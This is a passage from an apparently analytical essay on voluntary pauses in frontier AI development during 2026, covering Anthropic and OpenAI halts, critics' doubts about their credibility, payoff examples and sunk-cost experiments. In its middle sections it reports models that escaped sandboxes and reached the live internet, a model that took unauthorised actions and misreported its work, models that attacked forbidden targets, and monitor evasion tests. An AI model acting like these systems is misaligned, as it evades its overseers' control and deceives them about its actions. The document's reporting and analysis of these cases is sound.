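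China would also have to believe that the pause was real. *Global Times* had already treated Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back, and Chinese officials are unlikely to trust evaluators chosen by American companies. They would learn even less about American intentions from one company stopping alone. To convince China, the American government would probably have to show Chinese inspectors some of its chip records and data centres, which would give them a close look at the industry it was trying to keep ahead.

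## The view that promises to slow down serve the companies that make them

American critics distrusted Amodei's call for a slowdown as much as *Global Times* did, though most of them suspected a commercial motive. Some think the danger is mostly hype, while others think it is real and that Anthropic is adding to it. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a commentary hostile to both camps, describes a "MisAnthropic Statement" that safety advocates including Max Tegmark and Nate Soares issued the day before Anthropic's stock market listing. They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions.

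Critics complain that Anthropic won't stop alone, that nobody can check its delays, that its proposed rules would keep competitors out, and that its warnings come when it has something to sell. All of this could be true even if Anthropic's leaders are sincerely afraid of what they are building.

### Sincerity and credibility

A promise to slow down can be sincere without being credible, because leaders who mean it may still have reason to break it when the time comes to keep it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, separates sincerity from credibility better than most critics do. Karpf, a scholar of political communication, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its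 way.

The firm in the opening section's example gets 10 by continuing after a failed safety test and 4 by pausing. Suppose its chief executive sincerely cares about safety, which raises the value of pausing to 7 for him. He will still continue, because continuing is worth 10. Now suppose his successor doesn't care about safety but expects a lawsuit that would cost the firm 7 if it continued. She will pause, because continuing is worth 3 to her and pausing is worth 4.

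An executive whose concern added more than 6 to the value of pausing would pause even without a lawsuit, so his promise would be credible. But outsiders can't measure how much he cares, and he may not keep his job.

Several critics base this argument on incentives and don't accuse anyone of lying. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, write that the founders of both companies feared unrestrained corporate development of AI, and that market incentives then turned their own companies into examples of it. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, accepts Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing its promise to pause. The post's concern is that the promise disappeared once it became a disadvantage, without anyone having to lie. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down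 AI Research* cites the precedent of Boeing, which presumably never wanted its planes to crash but hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

Alberto defends Amodei by pointing out that Amodei called for safety regulation long before he had any power to bring it about, and that having investors to satisfy doesn't stop him from caring about other things. This is a good answer to people who call Amodei a fraud, but it doesn't address Karpf's argument.

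Self-interest can also make a promise easier to believe. In April, Anthropic declined to release Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities. *AI wars*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, says the company was acting to limit its own liability. If so, outsiders could expect Anthropic to keep showing restraint for as long as it faced that liability, even though its motive was selfish. So Karpf goes too far when he writes, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned. Laws and lawsuits can bring them closer together, which is why Karpf wants the government to enforce the rules.

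### Why a worried company might not stop

David Sacks, an investor who often criticizes Amodei, asked why the companies need a government to stop them. He said they could simply agree not to build superintelligence, and that demanding their preferred regulations first would look like "blackmail of the public and the political system" (The Indian Express, *Should frontier AI development slow down?*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who opposes a coordinated slowdown, wrote that every lab already has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to move at a safe pace (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*). If they are right, a company that keeps training while it waits for others has shown that it would rather keep training than slow down.

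But it has shown only that it would rather race than pause alone, and a company that would gladly join a general halt may feel the same. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic explained in June that a pause by one lab would change who leads the field without creating the broader deliberation needed now.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's June proposal was a genuine call to slow down. He also said there was no chance of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree to one. If he is right about Musk, Anthropic might not slow down even if its proposal was sincere, so its failure to slow down is poor evidence of insincerity.

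The reply works much better for long stops than for short ones. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. A week later, Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start work on showing that its development was safe. Executives at Anthropic's main rival therefore thought a company could do something useful by itself. Sacks's objection is strongest against a company that does nothing until Congress acts.

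### Delays against an unseen schedule

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's reason for delaying pretraining by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough for training to begin. If late chips had caused the delay, the company could still have announced it as a safety measure.

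The blog makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's promise not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides which research counts as safety research. Amodei says in his essay that an evaluator could judge this, but he doesn't promise that anyone will check or publish a record of how staff used the model.

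Anthropic would have taken a legal risk by inventing the delay, however, because it told investors in October that it was postponing a pretraining run by more than a month, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic rescheduled something. But the company can honestly say in January that it is satisfied with its own work.

METR's staff inside Anthropic could probably tell when the run starts, but Karpf expects evaluators like them to lose their independence. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argues that an evaluator who does similar work at a nearby desk for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. If evaluators earn as much as Anthropic's staff, he expects the money to come from people who have invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron before both firms collapsed.

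A friendly evaluator could more easily give the company the benefit of the doubt about a model's risk than about when a training run started. But even an independent evaluator can't tell how long the company delayed a run without seeing the original schedule.

### Rules that suit the companies in front

Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, explains why the companies might want a slowdown even if they believed none of their own warnings. Customers can easily switch chatbots, so each company has to keep paying for better models to keep its customers. The companies would all be better off if they stopped competing, but a pact to do so would break antitrust law. It would also leave the market open to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which he says are only four months behind.

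Doctorow argues that a scare about superintelligence solves both problems, because a frightened government could permit the pact and ban the Chinese models. He adds that big technology companies have colluded before, for instance by secretly agreeing not to recruit one another's top engineers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, calls the leading companies' request "a cartel by any other name". Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block supports outside evaluation but opposes limits that the leading labs negotiate among themselves. In Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026), he says "preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective".

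If Doctorow is right about the companies' finances, a joint promise to slow down is easier to believe. Fudenberg and Koh assumed that racing together increases both companies' profits, but it would reduce them if each company's progress hurt its rival more than it helped the company itself. If β in their model is 2.5 and the other numbers stay the same, pacing is worth 0.308 times current profit and racing 0.286, even if there is no danger. Each company could still gain by cheating in secret, as members of a cartel often can, but both would want the arrangement to last.

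Companies that promised to slow down out of self-interest would keep the promise only where it saved them money. They would willingly cut back on training expensive models, but they would have no commercial reason to stop using a dangerous one internally. They would also want to keep newcomers out, so the rules they ask for are useful evidence of their motives.

Amodei denies that he wants to shut anyone out. Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* quotes him as writing that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Fortune (2026) reports his claim that the company tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". The law he proposed in November would partly do that, because it would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. The leaders would be the first to face the 60-to-90-day wait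 before building on a new model, while companies further behind could keep catching up.

A smaller company would lose that advantage when it approached the frontier, and Tech Trenches points out that it would then face the same costs with far less money. If compliance cost $200 million, for example, Anthropic could cover it with 0.25% of the $81 billion it raised in its listing, while a company with $2 billion would have to spend 10%.

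The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress is better evidence for the sceptics. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though after the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to revise that wording. Mowshowitz thought it stronger in some ways than a rival bill but not clearly better than no bill. Because Anthropic publicly asked for a way to slow or stop AI development but privately drafted one that would be so hard to use, people have good reason to doubt how much it wants to stop.

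Some critics oppose new rules no matter who writes them. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policies the greatest threat to small technology companies, the kind their venture capital firm backs. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, argued on the firm's podcast that governments were rushing to regulate AI before they understood it, and that existing laws may already cover many of the risks (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, *Steven Sinofsky*, 2026). Both arguments predate Amodei's September essay, and neither depends on his motives. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* offers a good reply to Sinofsky, which is that liability and insurance depend on somebody being able to pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody could after a large enough catastrophe.

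### Warnings and share sales

Anthropic first suggested a slowdown in June, days after it filed confidentially to go public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or presenting its products as so good that they are dangerous. In September, Stoller's *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) contrasted the alarm among Anthropic's staff with an upcoming listing that would make many of them rich. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's September essay, and that his November essay came eleven days after the listing.

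The blog's author admits that he can't prove anyone planned this, and the coincidence is less striking than it looks. If a company has ten evenly spaced launches or financing events a year, about 63% of dates fall within eleven days of one, and three dates chosen at random would all do so a quarter of the time.

The September call wasn't obviously good for the listing either. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported speculation that the banks handling the sale might lower the valuation or postpone the sale. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges also worried some startup customers. AI stocks fell after the call, though the investor Gene Munster thought the market had overreacted. He expected only a slight slowdown, which he compared to going from 200 miles an hour to 195. An executive who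 cared only about the share price could have promoted the company in less risky ways.

The filing's own warnings are much weaker evidence of concern. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia, told Hindustan Times that disclosing the risks limits a company's liability for fraud if disaster strikes. A company would therefore have a good reason to include the warnings even if it didn't believe them.

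The listing probably matters more for what Anthropic does next than for what it wanted in September. Common Dreams argued that shareholders' expectations and spending the company can't cancel would give it a powerful incentive not to pause, even if its own safety researchers recommended it. Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and said OpenAI would not list in 2026. He gave up very little by saying so, because OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until 2027.

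### Telling a costly pause from a convenient one

A pause is stronger evidence that a company cares about safety if a company that cared only about profit would have been unlikely to do the same. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company would sacrifice profit for safety. If companies that would do so pause 60% of the time when pausing would cost little, and purely commercial ones pause 50% of the time, seeing a pause raises the observer's estimate only to 55%. If those figures are 40% and 5% when pausing would cost a lot, seeing a pause raises the estimate to 89%.

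Working out what a company gave up by pausing is therefore more useful than arguing about its motives. Amodei lists several decisions that he says show Anthropic's commitment to safety, including its strict filters against biological weapons, its support for export controls and its delay of Mythos. He concedes that anyone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these decisions, but thinks that other considerations left it little choice in several cases.

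Amodei says that holding Mythos back from February to June probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. Outsiders can partly check that claim against the dates on which rivals released similar models. To check a delay in pretraining, they would need an evaluator who had seen a dated schedule before the company announced anything. The evaluator could then check whether the chips, data and staff were ready on the original date. If they were, the company gave up time it could have used. For the 14-day rule, the equivalent evidence would be a log of every job that used the new model.

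Even with perfect records, the November delay would be weak evidence, because Lifland's estimates suggest that such a delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only a few days. A better test would come if a rival released a stronger model in January while Anthropic's security work was still unfinished. Anthropic would then have a strong commercial reason to start training, and waiting would bring a loss that investors and competitors could see. Choosing to wait would be good evidence of what its present leaders want. But the loss would be a sunk cost in Fearon's sense, so it would not stop them from making the opposite choice the next time.

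## What companies paused in 2026 and how rivals responded

Several times in 2026, a leading developer stopped or held back some of its own work without a law requiring it. The last of these was Anthropic's pretraining delay. All the cases below involve Anthropic or OpenAI. They lasted from eleven days to about four months, and none stopped all of the company's work.

| Case | What stopped | How long | Trigger | What ended it | How outsiders learned |
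|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos | General release | About four months, to June | Skill at hacking | Safeguards against misuse | Announcement in April |
| OpenAI: long-running model | Use by staff | Some weeks | Model got round its containment | New monitoring | Post on 20 July, afterwards |
| OpenAI: models due for release | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack | Tighter security and monitoring | Post on 18 August, afterwards |
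| OpenAI: largest planned run | Reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | Same attack, and signs of critical hacking skill | New security requirements | Same post, during the hold |
| OpenAI: most capable models | Training, testing and tool use | 11 days, to 1 October | Agent reached the internet | Repairs and attack tests | Report on 25 September, during the halt |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Shelved | Poor alignment results | A later model replaced it | Press report on 28 September |
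| Anthropic: next flagship | Pretraining | At least six weeks, to January | No incident | Still on hold | Share filing on 26 October |
| Anthropic: some newer models | General release | Open-ended | Weak detection of misuse | Still on hold | Essay on 30 November |

The companies made all these decisions themselves, and they rarely named the person or committee responsible.

### A finished model kept from the public

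On 7 April Anthropic announced that it had built Mythos and would not release it generally. The model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks with little human help. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that selling it to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers a way into every major operating system. He called it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer had at first kept from the public altogether.

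About 50 organisations did get access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair software before attackers had similar tools. According to Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?*, they included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic. Anthropic released the model to the public in June, once its safeguards against hacking were in place, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚* (2026), a Chinese account of the episode.

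Outsiders learned only in October how long Anthropic had held Mythos back. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, in a defence of the company written that month, put the delay at four months, which implies that training ended in February. Rivals didn't know about the delay for its first two months, so they couldn't respond to it.

Anthropic had a large lead at the time. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* reports that Mythos scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%. R&D World also suspected that a chip shortage had influenced the decision. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped subscribers from using Claude through some outside agent tools, and its website had been up only 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days. If Anthropic couldn't have served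 Mythos to the public anyway, it gave up less revenue than it seemed to. But if a chip shortage were the only reason, Anthropic would more likely have raised its prices than given its partners $100 million in credits.

### OpenAI's summer pauses

In OpenAI's first known halt of the year, staff stopped using a model that could work on one task for a long time after it got round its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment meant to contain it. OpenAI had already restored access when it disclosed the incident on 20 July, the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It tested its new monitoring by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The monitoring caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything it missed to be low-severity.

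A company that hasn't said what would end its pause can end it whenever it likes. A post on the Alignment Forum, *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, complained that nobody has worked out when a developer should resume. It reported searching the literature for a number or a framework and finding almost nothing except a scale for how well a company protects its model weights. The literature usually says that the risk must fall to an acceptable level, but doesn't define "acceptable". Alaga and Schuett have proposed a higher bar for restarting than for stopping, but they too leave open which safeguards would be adequate.

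The Hugging Face attack led to a wider stop. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each job separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, while it isolated its research systems better and extended its monitoring. By the time the public heard about this pause, OpenAI had already resumed smaller-scale training.

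OpenAI was also cautious because it had concluded on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safety thresholds. A model at that level can find and exploit flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that a significant number of other Astra jobs were waiting for more secure systems, and that safety work had priority.

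The large run restarted on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so holding them back didn't stop it from finishing the current one. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first for a limited group. Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reported that OpenAI had built the model with its largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 chips.

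OpenAI justified the launch with its own tests. In one, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether the models would make unauthorised attacks through a simulated software supplier. Astra behaved worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in that test, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results may be right, but OpenAI itself decided which evidence was good enough.

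### The September halt

On 20 September an OpenAI model escaped again. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during training, but it found a gap in the filter on internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted that its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet (IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*). The company stopped that training run and later decided to stop all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models.

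This time OpenAI said it would end the halt once it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had done more attack testing. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company had its own agents attack its research systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed on 1 October. It abandoned training of the model that had escaped, and it now trains frontier models without internet access.

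The condition was more specific than in the earlier cases, but OpenAI still had to interpret it. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that its agents found no way out that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. A stricter interpretation might have required evidence that the agents could find no way out at all. The public learned about the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

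The escape also tested OpenAI's rule that staff must pause a run if they cannot dismiss an alert within 30 minutes. By Mint's account, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. The rule covers likely violations of critical security boundaries, and OpenAI may have classed this alert as less serious at first. If it did not, its staff were about two hours late in following a rule that is easy to comply with.

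### The release that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In tests, the model sometimes took actions the user had not authorised, without asking, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

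OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives this decision as an example of pacing. OpenAI probably lost some sales, but a company that sells agents to businesses has an ordinary commercial reason to hold back an agent that exceeds its instructions and lies about its work. The wait was also short, as OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026).

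### Anthropic's autumn delay

Anthropic first disclosed its pretraining delay on 26 October in a filing for its share sale, saying it wanted to protect its model weights from theft. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei added the dates of the delay and a second purpose, better alignment. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic has used the delay to move staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running finished models to security, alignment and monitoring. It moved dozens of people and is now moving well over 100. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory in January.

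Anthropic is also holding back the general release of some newer models until it can detect misuse better. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that it postponed the full internal use of one frontier model as well. Amodei called such delays costly. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* noted that updated versions of Anthropic's top models, Fable and Mythos, came out on 9 November. Customers therefore had new products to buy during the pretraining delay.

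Anthropic's other new measure is a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. Safety work can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor because it limits how quickly each model can speed up work on the next.

Suppose, for illustration, that each new model helps to build its successor in 90 days. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days and reduce a company's output from about 4.1 generations a year to 3.5. If the cycle later shrank to 30 days because models had improved, the same wait would cut the number from about 12 to 8. A fixed wait therefore slows a company proportionally more as self-improvement speeds up. With the 90-day cycle, the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would cut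 the 4.1 generations to between 2.0 and 2.4. These figures assume that no useful work happens during the wait, but researchers could keep working with the previous model.

### What rivals did meanwhile

Hassabis endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, and within ten weeks Google had released four Gemini 4 models, the last on 18 November. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow. On 28 October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked one of the four models, Gemini 4 Carbon, first on its general index (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra that month.

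The endorsement set no limit on releases, so Google broke no promise, even if its releases look bad. It must also have begun work on these models well before September. The releases are better evidence that an endorsement requires no sacrifice than that Google took advantage of OpenAI's restraint.

Meta never endorsed a joint slowdown. It released its Muse Spark model on 8 April, one day after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos. Artificial Analysis scored Muse Spark at 52, just below the 53 of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had already released. Meta was too far behind to take the lead while Anthropic waited. In August, PYMNTS contrasted Meta with OpenAI under the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

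Anthropic didn't join OpenAI's August pause either. It said it did not need to slow down, The Next Web reported. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, two days after OpenAI's model had escaped and three days before OpenAI told anyone about the resulting halt. Because OpenAI hadn't yet announced that halt, Anthropic was very unlikely to have been exploiting it and couldn't have reciprocated.

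Fudenberg and Koh model the time it takes to discover that a rival has sped up. In 2026, companies also took time to disclose their own slowdowns. OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause after it had ended and its September halt five days in. But Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay before November, when the run had been due to start, so rivals had time to match it. None had announced a similar delay by early December.

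An older case shows that private restraint can achieve little. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished its first Claude model but held it back for more testing, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Amodei told TIME he suspected he had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut" (TIME's *Inside Anthropic*). The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

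Rivals have matched some precautions that a company can take without falling behind. OpenAI was already planning to limit a cybersecurity product to a small group of partners when Anthropic did the same with Mythos in April. In September, OpenAI kept Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for selected testers and defenders. It also followed Anthropic in pledging to admit evaluators, though on weaker terms. A long halt to training is harder to copy because a company that stops could fall behind.

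### The delays beside the gaps between companies

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If a few months means three, a six-week delay is a little under half of that gap. OpenAI's two-week pause is about 15% of it, and its September halt is about 12%. Anthropic held Mythos for four months, the only one of these delays longer than the gap. Amodei also puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, and six weeks is between 12% and 23% of that.

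A week's delay also holds back more progress than it used to. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports both the delay and METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of work now would produce about as much improvement as twelve weeks did then.

These comparisons probably exaggerate what the companies gave up, since Lifland estimated that a delay like Anthropic's would set back dangerous capabilities by only a few days. The Mythos delay is even harder to compare because Anthropic had already built the model, though holding back the product did give rivals time to catch up in the market.

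OpenAI's two main halts stopped some or all of its most advanced reinforcement learning for about 25 of the 72 days between 21 July, when it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and 1 October, if the first halt fell entirely within that period. It still launched Astra in early September. When Google released its fourth Gemini 4 model in November, Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, ranked it third, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that had paused. This is decent evidence that a leading developer can stop some of its work for weeks and stay in the lead. It doesn't show what a six-month halt would do, and how far Anthropic's pretraining delay set it back won't be clear until its next flagship is due.

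### Whether promises or incidents made them stop

A company that pauses when pausing is in its interest has not shown that it would do so against its interest. In the opening section's example, the firm earned 10 by continuing and 4 by pausing. After its agents had escaped twice, OpenAI may have valued continuing at much less than 10, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits and a worse scandal. If continuing was worth only 3, OpenAI would have paused even without a promise.

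Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had promised its main pauses in advance. According to EdexLive, Altman described the August pause as in line with OpenAI's commitment to step in when capabilities outran safety, but that broad commitment doesn't specify which activity should stop or for how long. Anthropic finished training Mythos in the same month it withdrew its promise to pause. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that Amodei did not offer to slow down alone in September. Anthropic then delayed its pretraining run anyway.

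Anthropic therefore seems to have held back more in 2026, without a general promise to pause, than it did while it had one. This partly supports Karnofsky's view that the promise was never the main source of the company's caution. But the models were also far more dangerous by then. Also, outsiders can plan around a company's restraint only if they know about it beforehand.

A written rule had the most influence in the case of Astra. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards for a model with critical hacking ability, both during development and before release, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. The framework that Karnofsky described in 2024 was stricter, since it ruled out further development of a model that still rated critical after safeguards. Under the 2026 rules, OpenAI confirmed the critical rating on 1 September and launched the model two days later.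 The rule helped cause a delay but let OpenAI decide how long it lasted. The Hugging Face attack had happened only weeks before, so nobody can say how much the rule would have achieved by itself.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, none of which announced a halt to training in response. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, and Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. Google admitted in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. OpenAI's incident was much larger, and the company also had signs of Astra's abilities to worry about.

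But OpenAI interrupted training already under way only when one of its models had recently escaped. Without such an incident, the two companies either kept a finished model from the public or postponed a run that had not begun. This may be because interrupting a run leaves expensive chips and a whole team idle, while postponing one lets a company plan other work for them. With so few cases, it could also be chance.

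The incidents led to some new rules. Eight days after the September escape, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI set these requirements before it knew which models would fail them, so a pause under them would be better evidence about its commitments than the 2026 pauses are. It still calls a full safety case an aspiration, and it can decide for itself when the documents are good enough.

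## How money spent and money owed affect the decision to stop

A developer may find it hard to stop a training run halfway because it has spent a great deal on the run and still owes money for the chips. Of the two, only the money still owed can be a good reason to continue. A developer gives up much less by stopping if it can resume later.

### A half-finished training run

Suppose a developer has spent $500 million of the $1 billion needed for a pretraining run, and the half-trained model then does badly on a safety test. The developer thinks the result is as likely to be a false alarm as a real one. If the alarm is false, the finished model will be worth $1.2 billion. If it is real, the developer will lose $400 million to lawsuits and repairs. The finished model is therefore worth $400 million on average, and finishing it will cost another $500 million.

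If the developer can avoid all of the remaining $500 million by stopping, it should stop, because finishing would lose it $100 million. The first $500 million is a sunk cost, meaning money the developer can't recover whatever it does next. It paid for a half-trained model, so finishing costs $500 million rather than $1 billion, but it doesn't otherwise affect the choice. If the first half had cost $5 billion, stopping would still be better by $100 million.

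Now suppose that $300 million of the remaining cost is rent on chips, which the developer must pay whether or not it stops. Stopping then saves only $200 million. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, finishing is better than stopping by $200 million. The rental contract has reversed the decision, although the model is no safer. But if customers would pay $250 million to use the chips during the same period, finishing also means giving up that income. Finishing then costs $450 million, and stopping is again better, by $50 million.

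The developer can also pause. Training software regularly saves copies of the model, so pausing need not destroy the work already done. Suppose two months of study would show whether the alarm was false, the delay would reduce the value of a good model by $150 million, and restarting would cost $20 million. The developer would then finish the run and gain $580 million if the alarm proved false, or abandon the run if the alarm was real. Pausing would be worth $290 million on average, far more than finishing at once or giving up.

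Pausing remains the best choice unless the delay costs more than $730 million, which could happen if a close rival were about to release a better model. High restart costs can also make it better to continue. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) showed that a firm may sensibly keep operating at a loss when closing and reopening are both expensive. A developer that keeps its team and its data centre space can pause at lower cost, so others have more reason to believe that it will.

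These figures include only the developer's own losses. If a dangerous model would also do $10 billion of harm to other people, the choice that is best for the developer could be terrible for those people.

### Experiments on throwing good money after bad

People often let sunk costs influence their decisions. When someone puts more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in, psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

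Barry Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play an executive allocating research money. Half of them first chose which of two divisions would get $10 million. The others were told that a predecessor had made that choice. Staw then told each student that the chosen division had done well or badly, and gave the student another $20 million to split between the two divisions. Students who had made the first choice themselves and were told that the division had done badly gave it about $13.1 million on average. The other three groups averaged between about $8.4 million and $9.4 million.

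Failure alone had little effect, since students who inherited a failing division gave it about as much money as those who inherited a successful one. Students who were responsible for the failure gave more, which suggests they wanted to justify their first decision. If this carries over to AI companies, the executive who approved a training run is the wrong person to decide whether to continue it.

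*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports an experiment in which 60 people buying season tickets at a university theatre were randomly assigned to pay either the full price of $15 or a reduced price. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price went to about 4.1 plays on average, while those with discounts went to about 3.3. Everyone could see the same plays, so the groups differed only in the price they had already paid. The difference in attendance had disappeared by the second half of the season.

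In one experiment, students imagined running an aircraft company that had invested $10 million in developing a plane that radar couldn't detect. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a better plane. About 85% of the students said they would still spend the last of the money to finish theirs. When the question didn't mention any earlier spending, only 17% said they would spend $1 million to develop the inferior plane.

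The plane question is closest to a half-finished training run, but its two versions differed in how near the project was to completion as well as in how much had been spent. In *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, Conlon and Garland (1993) varied spending and completion separately, and found that nearness to completion made people continue while the amount spent made little difference. A training run with a week left might therefore be hard to stop even if it had been cheap.

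### How well the findings hold up

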